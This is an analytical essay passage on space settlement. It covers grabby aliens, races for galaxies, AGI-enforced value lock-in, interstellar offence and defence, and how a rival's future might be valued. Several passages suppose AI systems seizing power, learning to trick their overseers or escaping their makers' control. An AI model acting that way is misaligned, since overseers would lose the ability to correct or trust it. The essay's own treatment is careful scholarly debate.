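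Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, models expanding civilisations as bubbles that appear at random and grow until they touch, as in boiling water. In his basic scenario, the bubbles grow at half the speed of light, and one new civilisation appears every billion years per 100 cubes of the size just described, wherever there is still room. Civilisations would then already fill about 88% of the universe. One that started today would end up with about 300 times the volume of the Virgo Supercluster, and a very early one with several hundred times as much as that. Olson chose these numbers for convenience and doesn't offer them as a forecast.

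*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* reduces the problem to two unknowns: how fast such civilisations expand and how often they appear.

The 2020 paper also assumes that they all expand at the same speed. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues try to estimate such unknowns from evidence. They use "grabby" for aliens that expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the places they occupy.

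Their argument starts from the puzzle of why we appeared so early. They assume that intelligent life needs several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T grows as Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long would have a million times the chance. Most stars outlast the Sun, and some last about two thousand times as long, so we would expect most civilisations to appear long after ours.

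Grabby aliens would explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history. If they will soon fill the universe, civilisations like ours can't appear later, because there will be no empty places left. Hanson and colleagues estimate that such aliens already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and that our descendants could meet them in about 200 million to two billion years. We don't see them because they expand at more than half the speed of light, so we would have little warning before they arrived.

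On these estimates, each civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2% of the 20 billion that Ord counts as reachable, so other civilisations would take nearly all of the reachable universe however soon we left.

A simple calculation shows how much a delay would matter. Suppose we and the aliens expand towards each other at the same speed and would meet in T years if we left now. If we leave d years late, we keep a share of our territory equal to

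(1 − d/2T)³

This ignores cosmic expansion and treats every direction as if aliens were equally close, which exaggerates the loss.

| Time until we would meet | Loss from a 1,000-year delay | Loss from a million-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million years | 0.025% | 23% |
| 200 million years | 0.00075% | 0.75% |
| 2 billion years | 0.000075% | 0.075% |

The first row is an extreme case. Hanson and colleagues give detailed figures for two scenarios, and in one of them we have a 1% chance of meeting aliens within six million years. Even if we met them that soon, waiting 1,000 years would lose only one part in 4,000. That delay would lose 1% only if aliens expanding at half the speed of light were already within about 150,000 light years, barely outside the Milky Way. The prospect of meeting aliens is therefore a poor reason to rush a decision that might take a few centuries.

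Alien civilizations are a better reason not to wait for millions of years than the expansion of the universe is. If we would meet them in 200 million years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 1.3 million years, compared with 50 million if the expansion of the universe were the only reason not to wait. This makes it harder to accept Bostrom's description of several million years as "brief".

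The estimates of Hanson and colleagues depend heavily on the hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions the reasons for believing in them and proposes a testable alternative, but doesn't claim to disprove them. If there were no hard steps, our early arrival would be less puzzling, and we would have less reason to expect a meeting on this timescale. But there could be more rivals, because the alternative makes beings like us more likely to evolve.

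In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) calculates, without relying on hard steps, that if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, the probes would have filled half the universe by now. Ten times as many launches would have filled 99.9% of it. At nearly the speed of light, launches from one galaxy in a billion would be enough to fill half.

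If such probes prevent new civilisations from appearing, we could only find ourselves in a place they hadn't reached. We could then infer little about the rest of the universe from an empty neighbourhood, including how rarely anyone launches probes. Kipping shows that a universe about 63% full is the most likely under a way of reasoning that favours universes with more observers like us. He presents this as a rough guide, and philosophers still disagree about whether to reason this way.

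We might also fail to notice aliens who were already expanding. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without producing much visible waste heat or large structures. Aliens could also go unseen because they expand quickly. In one of Olson's scenarios, probes travel at 94% of light speed and take 800 million years to visibly change the places they reach. In that scenario, civilisations have taken 98.8% of the universe, but observers in only 2.5% of the remainder could see any sign of it. Hanson and colleagues accept that if aliens are hard to see, we can't infer how fast they expand from an empty sky.

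Armstrong and Sandberg argue that an alien civilisation content to leave the universe empty could fear that someone less restrained would get there first. Since the probes need few resources, the civilisation might send them everywhere just to keep others out. If many civilisations reasoned this way, more of them would expand, and most would do so defensively.

### Would a race burn up the prize?

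A race could also waste the resources the racers want. In Hanson's 1998 model, a colony at the very front of the expansion launches many probes, but on average only one survives to found another colony. If two survived, settlers could accept fewer surviving colonies in return for more speed, and those who did would pull ahead. This would continue until the average fell to one. A colony might use everything it had to launch a trillion probes, only one of which would found another colony.

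Hanson expects racers to leave some resources unused. He compares them to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". Settlers in a hurry would ignore anything that took too long to exploit, which might include most of the matter in stars. The few who stayed behind would mostly want to catch up with the front, so they wouldn't build lasting civilisations from what was left. Slower settlers with other aims might build them later, which would make the loss much smaller.

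Armstrong and Sandberg reply that the competition Hanson describes needs many generations. Settlers crossing the Milky Way in jumps of ten light years would go through about 10,000 generations, which gives selection plenty of time to favour the fastest. But a civilisation could send probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe could send others directly to the stars around it. That would take only two or three generations, so the founders' plans would have much less time to change.

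Sandberg adds that the launches would use little matter. If a civilisation could convert matter perfectly into energy, the mass of one solar system would be enough to send at least 5,000 tonnes of probes, at 96% of the speed of light, towards each of the about 10²² stars in the reachable universe. Using up a solar system would be terrible for anybody living in it, but its mass would be a negligible share of what the settlers could gain.

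Competition could still make them use much more energy than they needed to. Going at 99.9% of light speed instead of 99% takes about three and a half times as much energy and saves about 9,000 years on a journey of a million light years. The time saved could be decisive for one group if its rivals stayed at 99%. But if they all sped up, they would all use the extra energy without gaining an advantage.

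The waste could be worse once everyone had reached the top speed. Sandberg notes that rivals might then send huge numbers of extra probes as "lottery tickets". Suppose each group's chance of winning a prize equals its share of the total spent on trying to win it. Two equal groups would each do best by spending a quarter of the prize's value, which would use up half of it in total. Ten equal groups would use up 90%.

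But groups can't use up galaxies they haven't reached yet. If reaching the last star takes only two or three successive launches from the Sun, the rivals can waste at most a solar system on the first. For a race to consume a large part of the universe, they would have to keep competing at every stop, as Hanson's settlers do, or during the flight itself. Olson assumes that probes could scoop up gas as they flew and use it to make copies. That would allow many more generations, and the fastest probes would get to the gas first. It might not be practical, though, because accelerating a kilogram of gas to 99% of light speed takes as much energy as six kilograms of matter would release if fully converted.

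The disagreement between Hanson and his critics is therefore mainly about how many times the settlers would have to compete. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson accepts that the outcome also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during the crucial period. A single group with no rivals could choose the method that uses fewer resources. Several groups that distrusted each other might not be able to, even if all of them preferred it.

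The largest losses might come after the settlers arrived. Sandberg thinks most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the very distant future, when the universe is much colder and computing should take far less energy. He thinks using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. That figure applies only if a civilisation mainly wants computation and can't find a way to compute nearly as efficiently today. Even if the true factor were only ten, using everything early would lose 90% of the possible value, far more than any of the launches would.

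Saving resources for billions of years makes sense only if the owner expects to keep them. A group that feared its neighbours might burn its stars now to build weapons, or to get some use from them before somebody else did. Sandberg warns that groups separated by great distances could no longer enforce rules on each other, so they would need to agree on those rules before they left.

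## Whether the first settlers' gains would last

Delay matters most if early expansion is irreversible, because latecomers who expect to take territory from the first settlers have less reason to hurry. Expansion would be irreversible only if the first settlers could keep others out and they or their heirs went on pursuing the same goals. A group can hold its territory while its goals change, as Russia did under regimes with very different aims. It can also keep its goals without holding territory, as Jews kept their religion for nearly two thousand years without a state to defend it.

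### Storing a goal for a million years

Past rulers lost control of the future because they died and couldn't rely on their heirs or laws to carry out their wishes. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would remove these limits. They think people could preserve a very detailed description of almost any set of values without losing information, and could build AI-run institutions that faithfully pursued those values. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

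Storing an institution's values is the easy part of preserving them. A computer can attach a short check code to each copy of a file, use the codes to find damaged copies, and replace them from good ones. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies in different places, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in any year, and repairs the failures annually. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. The chance of this happening at any point in a trillion years is about one in 100 million.

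This assumes that the copies fail independently. If there were also a one-in-a-million chance each year of a single event that ruined them all, such as a flaw in the software that checks them, the values would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million years, however many copies the institution kept.

Stored values do nothing until somebody acts on them. Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, by William MacAskill, explains how a dominant power could use AI to enforce a constitution indefinitely:

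- It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
- It gives that AGI control of the police and army, or builds every armed machine to obey the constitution.
- It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
- As the working AGI learns and changes, it reloads the original to check that the newer version still has the same goals.

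MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to tell the US Supreme Court what they meant.

The conditions for lock-in are demanding. People would have to know how to give an AGI exactly the goals they intended and how to confirm that it had them. Lock-in would also require that nobody inside the system have the power to change it and that nobody outside be strong enough to overthrow it. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* on Cold Takes that his own treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and was backed by some informal notes by Riedel rather than an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* filled much of that gap, but it addresses what would be feasible, and nobody has built an institution of this kind.

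### Why early choices might persist

Almost everything about civilisation has kept changing so far, which suggests that the effects of today's choices will eventually fade. MacAskill thinks civilisation could still settle into a lasting state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. He thinks this could happen even without a world government, because people will gain more control over the future and face fewer disruptions.

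The control would come from technologies that might let people live indefinitely as digital minds, design successors who shared their views, or alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a favoured belief. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime that had designed its citizens to support it wouldn't need to watch them.

Disruptions would become rarer once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything it could, because no new invention would threaten its rulers. Borders would also stop moving if nobody could conquer anybody else.

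This last point is why MacAskill includes space settlement among his mechanisms. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first can keep them unless they choose to give or trade them away. A rule of finders keepers would permanently favour whoever was most powerful when the ships left, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Even a carefully designed allocation would make its designers' mistakes permanent.

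MacAskill suggests that the first ships could leave without a complete plan, carrying an AGI and small robots that would build an industrial base and a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. A civilisation could then claim galaxies first and hold its long reflection afterwards. This seriously challenges the usual case for waiting, but it requires the machines to obey messages that arrive thousands or even billions of years after launch.

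A regime might also make itself permanent in stages. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure its power for only ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the chance of collapse falls from one stage to the next. If the chance stayed at 10% per stage, the regime would have a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and a 4% chance of lasting thirty, or nearly 11 billion years. If the chance started at 10% and halved at each stage, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never collapsing.

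MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third this century, a more modest estimate than these examples might suggest.

### How fixed goals could fail

Past attempts at permanence have a poor record. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the last Soviet constitution lasted fourteen. The US Constitution has lasted much longer, but only with 27 amendments, one of which abolished slavery, which the original text had protected. MacAskill thinks the framers' liberal values might still last for an extremely long time in a modified form. These failures suggest that founders overestimate how long their arrangements will last, but they are fairly weak evidence about an AGI-run state, because none of these regimes could copy its founders or build its own police.

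An AGI's goals could also drift as it learned. If it enforced a constitution for a million years, it would have to learn about situations its makers had never imagined. Reloading the original version would only partly help, because somebody would have to brief it on the new situation, and its verdict might depend on the briefing. The institution could prevent drift by not letting its AGI learn at all, but it might then lose to a rival whose AGI did learn.

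The founders might also specify the wrong goals. An AGI told to protect human life might forbid anything dangerous, including most of what makes life interesting. The arrangement would last, but its founders wouldn't have wanted it. This risk is a reason to delay irreversible steps until people understand much better what they are asking for, but it is not a reason to think that early gains would be temporary.

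Internal division is a more promising source of change. A thousand copies of a dictator who wants to rule might each want to be in charge. Copies that shared an impersonal goal, such as spreading a religion, would have less to fight about, but could still come to disagree about how to pursue it, especially if they lived around different stars. JordanStone suggests that a central location could keep distant AI systems coordinated by sending them updates, but recognises that the location would be a dangerous single point of failure.

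Finally, something unforeseen might bring a regime down. This would be most likely at the beginning, when technology was changing fastest. Later surprises would come mainly from outside. Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, expects any ruler of Earth to meet aliens eventually.

These objections don't apply equally to every rival, and the rivals whose goals we would most like to see change may be the least likely to change them. A machine whose only goal is to spread has no reason to question that goal, while a liberal society that values open debate can't fix its conclusions in advance without giving up part of what it values.

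### Holding what one has settled

The offence-defence balance is the amount of resources an attacker needs, relative to the defender, to take or destroy what the defender holds. Rob Wiblin, of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a hypothetical war between two galaxies. The galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, about the distance from Andromeda to the Milky Way, and each belongs to a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and uses the energy of all its stars. The attacker can use lasers, fast projectiles or invasion ships.

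Lasers give no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. A combined beam of 10³⁵ watts, the power Wiblin supposes, would deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about two thousandths of a second. But the attacker would have to aim using information that would be five million years old when the beam arrived. It could still hit a star, whose path is predictable, but a habitat that had changed its speed by one kilometre a second could be anywhere within about 17 light years of its predicted position. A cautious defender would therefore take hydrogen out of its stars and spread it among billions of habitats on shifting orbits.

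Projectiles can look for their targets and steer towards them, but they travel slower than light, so the defender might see them coming. If it sees the launch, the warning it gets is

W = L(1/v − 1)

years, where L is the distance in light years and v is the projectile's speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

| Distance to the attacker | Warning at 50% of light speed | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
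| 4.37 light years (Alpha Centauri) | 4.4 years | 6 months | 16 days |
| 100 light years | 100 years | 11 years | 1 year |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 2.5 million years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

The defender only has to push a projectile off course, not destroy it. To make it miss by 10,000 kilometres, a defender acting a year before impact must change its sideways speed by about 30 centimetres a second. For a projectile travelling at 90% of light speed, laser light striking it from the side could do this with about one 500-millionth of the energy needed to launch it. The defender's real advantage would be much smaller, since most of the light would miss and the projectile could steer back until its fuel ran out. If the defender noticed the projectile only an hour before impact, the necessary change in speed would be nearly three kilometres a second.

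Invasion ships are the least promising weapon. They would have to slow down, and Wiblin notes that their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. They would then face a galaxy's industry with only what they had carried.

Distance also makes it hard to finish a war. An attacker 100 light years away couldn't learn whether its lasers had worked until 200 years after firing them, by which time the survivors might have rebuilt. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that a perfect first strike will always be far more complicated to prepare than an effective deterrent. The attacker has to find everything that could hit back, because the defender can retaliate if even a few hidden weapons survive.

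Wiblin concludes that whoever takes a galaxy first will probably keep it, so a race for territory lasting a few million years could decide who owns what from then on. The expansion of the universe would eventually make some of those borders permanent. Sandberg notes that a group that settles beyond the region a rival can ever reach has outrun that rival for good.

### What favours the attacker

Forethought notes in its essay that castles and later trenches gave defenders the upper hand until new weapons ended each advantage. A defensive advantage in space might last longer if it depended on distance, which no invention can shorten unless something can travel faster than light. But such an advantage will be smaller between neighbours.

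Even a Dyson swarm would be vulnerable to an attack from a nearby star, because its collectors can't move far from the light they collect. If a neighbour could aim the full output of an identical star at the swarm, the beam would be four times as intense as the swarm's own sunlight. This is because the beam would cover a disc as wide as the swarm, which has a quarter of the area of the sphere that the swarm's star lights. The attacker would lose some energy in making the beam, but could concentrate the rest on one part of the swarm at a time.

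Strong defence between stars doesn't imply that a country could protect its share of the Sun's energy, because within the solar system light travels between the inner planets in minutes and nobody can move a planet out of the way. Davidson's argument that a temporary economic lead could become permanent in the solar system requires a country to be able to protect that share, and there is much less evidence for this than for strong defence between stars.

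Surprise would help an attacker at any distance. The attacker could time projectiles to arrive with the first laser strike and split each one into many pieces to overwhelm the defences. It would do best against an unprepared civilisation. Wiblin points out that humanity, on one planet with a predictable orbit, is about as vulnerable as it could be. He thinks the chance of aliens destroying us in the next thousand years is very low, since none have done so in the past billion years. Still, a civilisation that stayed home for millions of years would be safer if it put some people and machines on unpredictable orbits around the Sun, which it could do without claiming any other star.

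New settlements would be vulnerable too. JordanStone expects fighting between spacecraft in a newly reached system to strongly favour the attacker. It might take about 20 years to build a first, partial Dyson swarm, after which the balance would shift towards the defender. If both systems have swarms, JordanStone guesses that the attacker would have to spend five times as much as the defender, and perhaps 20 times as much. Warning time and the ease of local repairs are among the reasons for thinking the defender would have the advantage, but the guess about its size isn't based on a calculation. JordanStone has also written that physics can probably settle which side has the advantage, but that the size of the advantage is hard to estimate.

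If this is roughly right, settlers would need to arrive about 20 years before anyone who might attack them. Ships travelling at 99.5% of light speed would have to cover about 3,900 light years to gain 20 years on ships travelling at 99%. In systems nearer the Sun, both groups would arrive while the system was still easy to take, so they might fight over it.

A ratio of five to one also wouldn't make conquest a net loss. Suppose a defender puts all its star's energy into a war that lasts a century, and the attacker uses slightly more than five times as much to win. The attacker has used about 500 years of one star's output to gain a star that may shine for billions of years. An empire with a thousand stars could easily supply that much energy, if it could deliver it to where the war is fought. Wiblin's claim that an attacker would almost certainly use up more than it could gain holds only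 if the defensive advantage is much larger or the defender can destroy the prize.

### Destroying the prize

In Sandberg's model of the race, settled stars are safe because their owners could make a scorched-earth threat to burn them rather than surrender them.

The threat has to be very credible to work against a cheap invasion. If invading costs a fraction x of what the star is worth, and the owner burns everything with probability b, invasion still pays on average when

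x < 1 − b

An invader that would spend only 1% of the star's value would therefore go ahead unless it thought the owner at least 99% likely to carry out its threat to burn the star. Once the owner has lost, it gains nothing by burning the star and may kill its own people, whom the invader could offer to spare in return for surrender. An automated system certain to carry out the threat would be more convincing, so an owner able to lock in its goals could also hold its territory more easily.

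A young settlement couldn't fully carry out a scorched-earth threat. Blowing the Sun apart would take as much energy as it gives out in tens of millions of years. A settler with only a Dyson swarm could wreck its collectors and factories, but the invader would still get the star and could rebuild within decades. Scorched earth is a strong defence only for an owner that can convert matter directly into energy, or that has already moved its star's fuel somewhere it can be thrown away.

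Partial destruction also discourages attack, because the harder the attacker fights, the less there is to capture. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models an invasion in which the attacker's force damages the territory and both sides use up resources whether or not they win. Even if the same effort uses equal resources on both sides, the defender is more than twice as likely to win as the attacker.

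Sandberg acknowledges that none of this would deter an invader that didn't want the resources. An invader that believed a neighbouring civilisation was full of suffering, or was about to attack, might be satisfied with a burnt-out star. *MAD with Aliens?* points out that civilisations at different stars could hardly verify each other's assurances without a visit, so such a fear would be hard to remove.

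### How this affects the case for delay

Whether territory is easy to defend and whether goals last are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

| | Goals stay fixed | Goals drift |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence is strong** | The first division of space is permanent, and so are the owners' aims. Waiting alone is most costly here, and rivals should agree on shares before anyone leaves. | Borders last but the owners' aims change. A party that waits still needs a secure share, but has less reason to fight over who goes first. |
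| **Defence is weak** | The strongest power can take what others have settled and use it for its own aims permanently. Waiting alone is safe only for a party that stays strong, and an agreed delay needs constant enforcement. | Little is permanent. Waiting alone loses the least territory here, and the main reason to agree on a delay is to avoid a long series of wars. |

Strong defence makes early gains permanent, which is a reason to hurry or to stop a rival. But it also lets a weaker power keep what it already holds, so that power doesn't have to strike first to survive. In the earlier example of two powers disputing a solar system worth 100, the declining power attacked because it could expect 48 from a war now and at most 36 from peace later. If strong defence cut its chance of conquering its rival from 60% to 30%, it could expect only 24 from a war, and would do better to keep any secure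 holding worth more than that.

Strong defence would protect only what a party already has. A country that held Earth securely while its rival took every other star would survive but lose nearly everything it might have had. Someone who wants to wait should therefore try to reserve a share first. Forethought proposes restricting grabs for resources beyond Earth and delaying widespread settlement, to keep options open. If defence is strong, the restrictions have to come before the claims, because nobody could remove the owners afterwards.

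If new settlements are weak and developed ones strong, as JordanStone describes, there is very little time to reverse a settlement. If a rival launched in secret, people at home would first see its work at a star L light years away L years after it began, and even a response at the speed of light would take another L years to arrive. A response could therefore arrive within 20 years of the start of work only at stars within ten light years, of which there are about a dozen.

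## Whether a rival's future would be worth less

Taking a star back from whoever settled it, or holding them back from settling it, does good only if they would have used it worse than somebody else would. In the earlier calculation about force, r is the worth of the rival's future relative to ours. People who agree on the rest of that calculation can still put r almost anywhere between zero and one, and some put it outside that range.

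### Neighbours, usurpers, machines and aliens

A foreign state is the easiest rival to judge, because people would still live in it. Even under a bad government, most of them would have friends, children and music, and their descendants might eventually get a better government. If that is realistic, r could be well above a half. But r would be much lower if the rulers could make their ideology permanent.

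A few people who seized power with the help of AI might be worse than a state. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, suggests they might even be worse than an AI that seized power itself. Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would, because people fall far short of those standards and today's AI models are already kinder, more patient and more honest than people.

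But whoever takes over won't be randomly selected. A commenter in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* pointed out that a takeover is itself evidence of bad values, and that we know much less about what AI systems will value than about what people value. Suppose we could score how good someone's values are, and people averaged 50 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, while AI systems averaged 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If the scores follow a bell curve and only those below 30 would seize power, the people who did so would average about 26 and the AI systems about 14. The AI systems that took over would then have worse values than the people who did, even though AI systems score higher on average.

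In an online debate about who should inherit the universe, one participant valued a future under aliens at 50 to 90% of a future under human control, and a future under AIs that had taken over at 10 to 30%. Aliens would have evolved in a position somewhat like ours, whereas training might have taught the AIs to trick their overseers and ruthlessly pursue reward. Another participant found this ranking bizarre, because AIs learn from human writing and their makers try to give them human values, which nobody has done for aliens. This objection is fair for AI in general but weaker for an AI that has seized power, since its makers' efforts have presumably failed. The aliens we met might also be machines that had escaped their makers' control.

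### Why the gap could be large

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A machine could understand moral philosophy better than anyone and still have the sole final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. More thinking wouldn't necessarily change that goal, because the machine wouldn't have made a mistake in pursuing it. If such a machine took the reachable universe and nothing it built could feel anything, r would be about zero.

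The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* makes the stronger claim that superintelligent AI would be indifferent to our wellbeing by default. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that people who expect an AI's future to be worthless often picture a stereotype, usually the paperclip maximiser, or assume that an AI's preferences will be random unless somebody makes an extraordinary effort. An AI's goals could easily differ from its makers' without being that empty.

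Human futures could also differ greatly in value. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace, do almost anything they like as long as they don't harm others, and have restored the natural world. They argue that even this could fall far short of the best feasible future. By their definition, the best future is more than twice as good as the common-sense utopia if a gamble with equal chances of the best future and extinction would be better than a guarantee of the utopia. Most people would surely refuse that gamble, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious.

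Their main reason is that a civilisation could make one serious mistake that none of its members noticed. If its members owned conscious software the way we own spreadsheets, most minds might have much worse lives than they could have had. If they gave every such mind a vote, digital minds could soon outnumber and outvote everyone else, which anyone who thinks human values have special importance would consider a disaster. Or they might fill the galaxies with machines in constant bliss, which would be wonderful if experience is all that matters, but a terrible waste if friendship and knowledge matter as well.

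Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the danger by treating the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With five factors,

V = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅

The average factor is 0.5, but the average value of V is only about 0.03. About one future in a thousand scores above 0.48, while the median future scores about 0.009, so a typical future has roughly 2% of the value of an exceptionally good one. A future that scored 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth would be worth only about 0.07. The model is deliberately crude, and its result depends on multiplying the factors. Someone who thinks that a happy world with little diversity still has most of the value of the best one would add the factors instead, and would find typical futures much closer to the best.

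This argument lowers the expected worth of our future as well as the rival's. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill puts our chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of the best feasible value. If our future would achieve 10% and a foreign state's would achieve 8%, r is 0.8, even though both fall far short of the best. A narrow target makes r small only if we are much more likely than the rival to hit it.

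Improving our own future is also a better option than fighting a rival. If our future would achieve 10% of the best feasible value, stopping a rival who was certain to win and whose future would be worth nothing would save that 10%. Raising the value of our own future from 10% to 20% would gain just as much.

A civilisation might reach the best future by aiming for it, even if very few possible futures are that good. Forethought notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them. If our side would search carefully for the best future and the rival wouldn't, r could be very low. But if our side gave up that search to win the race, it would lose much of its claim to be better.

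### When bigger is better

The answer also depends on whether value keeps growing with size. On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call linear views, doubling the resources doubles the value if they are used equally well. Suppose we would stay in the solar system and build the common-sense utopia, while a rival would settle all 20 billion reachable galaxies and get a thousandth as much value from each star. On a linear view, the rival's future would be vastly better than ours, and stopping it would be a catastrophe. Anyone with a linear view who wants to stop a rival must therefore expect somebody else to settle those galaxies and use them better.

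Other views put a ceiling on how good a future can be. If the ceiling is low, one happy star system might get halfway to it, and a fairly wasteful rival could come close to it by using more stars. But on some of these views, a small amount of misery can make a future much worse. Suppose a view counts good and bad things separately, with equal limits on each. If one happy star system gets halfway to the upper limit, an equally miserable one gets halfway to the lower limit. That would cancel half of the most that happiness could add, even if every other star system in the reachable universe were happy.

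Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this problem but creates another. A future in which a million galaxies of joy offset a million galaxies of misery would count as mostly great if it had one more happy star system. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that implausible and conclude that most reasonable views are hard to satisfy. Still, *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* emphasises that a future that achieved only a tiny share of what was possible could be far better than the world today, and that all the joy and freedom in it would be real.

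### Why the gap could be small

Hanson thinks people are wrong to compare the rival's future with one that keeps today's values. Descendants have always come to differ from their ancestors, and ours would probably differ enormously even without AI, so he sees much of the fear of AI as fear of change that would happen anyway. Machines that people design and train on human culture might also count as descendants.

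If each generation kept 95% of what its parents valued, only about 8% of our values would remain after 50 generations, or about 1,500 years. A rival that now shared a tenth of our values, and kept them, would by then share more of them than our descendants did.

There are two good replies to Hanson's argument. First, people often change their values for good reasons, and most of us are glad not to share our ancestors' views on slavery. Different values aren't necessarily worse, but a sudden replacement by machines might skip the arguments and experience that made those changes improvements. Second, AGI could make goals much easier to preserve, as its use for lock-in suggests. The argument is therefore strongest against someone who wants to stop a rival merely to preserve today's values, and weaker against someone who wants people to have time to improve them.

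The AI researcher Paul Christiano has asked when an AI that doesn't share its makers' goals would still be a good successor. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare such AIs to corporations as to our children, the comparison optimists tend to make, and that an automated soft-drinks company that spread across the universe to maximise its profits might not create anything of value.

Christiano's example of a possible good successor is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation. We could watch how it behaved and hand over our world only if it would do the same for a civilisation like ours. This is a kind of golden rule, since we might be in that civilisation's position ourselves. The test is hard to apply because a civilisation that would hand its world to anyone would fail, as its successor might be terrible. We would therefore have to predict how well it would judge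 other civilisations, including their ability to judge others. Christiano still strongly prefers an AI that tries to do what people want, because people could then decide about successors later.

*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* cites Christiano's distinction between deserving moral consideration and being a good successor. Many people think animals deserve moral consideration, but hardly anyone would put them in charge of the galaxy. A rival AI might likewise be conscious and capable of suffering, yet devote nearly all its resources to things that are neither valuable nor conscious.

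The rival's moral status would still matter, because good lives for its members would add to the worth of its future. If we were 70% sure that they would be conscious, and thought their lives would then be as good as ours, r would be about 0.7. r could exceed one if machines could support more conscious life with the same energy. A doubter can reply that a rival probably wouldn't produce much valuable experience by accident, because the most efficient way to make paperclips is unlikely to be the most efficient way to make happy minds.

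A rival's moral status also affects what we may do to it. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard both to avoid mistreating them and to keep them from threatening us. Switching off a dangerous AI could wrong it even if it would have ruled badly.

Finally, rivals might converge on the same moral view, as MacAskill hopes people would during a long reflection. Assadi notes that this wouldn't require moral truths to exist, because people who thought carefully about their own values might all reach similar views. If so, a rival that was willing to reflect could eventually build much the same future as we would.

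Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should give most high-stakes decisions to well-tested, aligned AIs that sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments, and that this would be much better than locking in current values. By the same standard, a rival that reflected on its values might do better than we would if we had stopped reflecting on ours. But the rival would converge on the right values only if it cared which values were right, and the orthogonality thesis implies that it might not.

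### If nobody chooses the future

All these comparisons assume that the winner gets the future it wants. Value erosion might prevent that. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two ways competition could gradually eliminate everything we care about while civilisation became more complex and productive.

In one scenario, people have copied their minds into computers and can replace parts of those minds. Anyone who buys a better module for arithmetic or planning gains an advantage, so others do the same. Eventually, specialised modules that aren't conscious might perform every useful function, and the economy would keep growing with nobody left to enjoy it.

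In the other, minds remain conscious but have time only for work. People partly use humour, art, sport and conversation to show potential partners and allies what they are like. If digital workers could prove their abilities more easily, those who still spent time on music might lose out to those who didn't. Bostrom thinks that under some conditions only a singleton could prevent this, by changing which kinds of life competition rewards. It might have to start early, before the minds that cared only about growth became too powerful to control.

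Assadi explains how such a result could become permanent. If technology eventually stops improving, there may never be another revolution to displace the practices that are most competitive at that point. Competition could also change what people want, so that by the time anyone could choose the future, their values would be different. Digital minds might lose traits that stopped being useful, as whales lost their feet.

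Competition may allow societies less freedom in the future than it does now. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make their economies less competitive. Assadi thinks they can do this because of two conditions, which may not last: people are much richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes too fast for the most competitive practices to spread everywhere.

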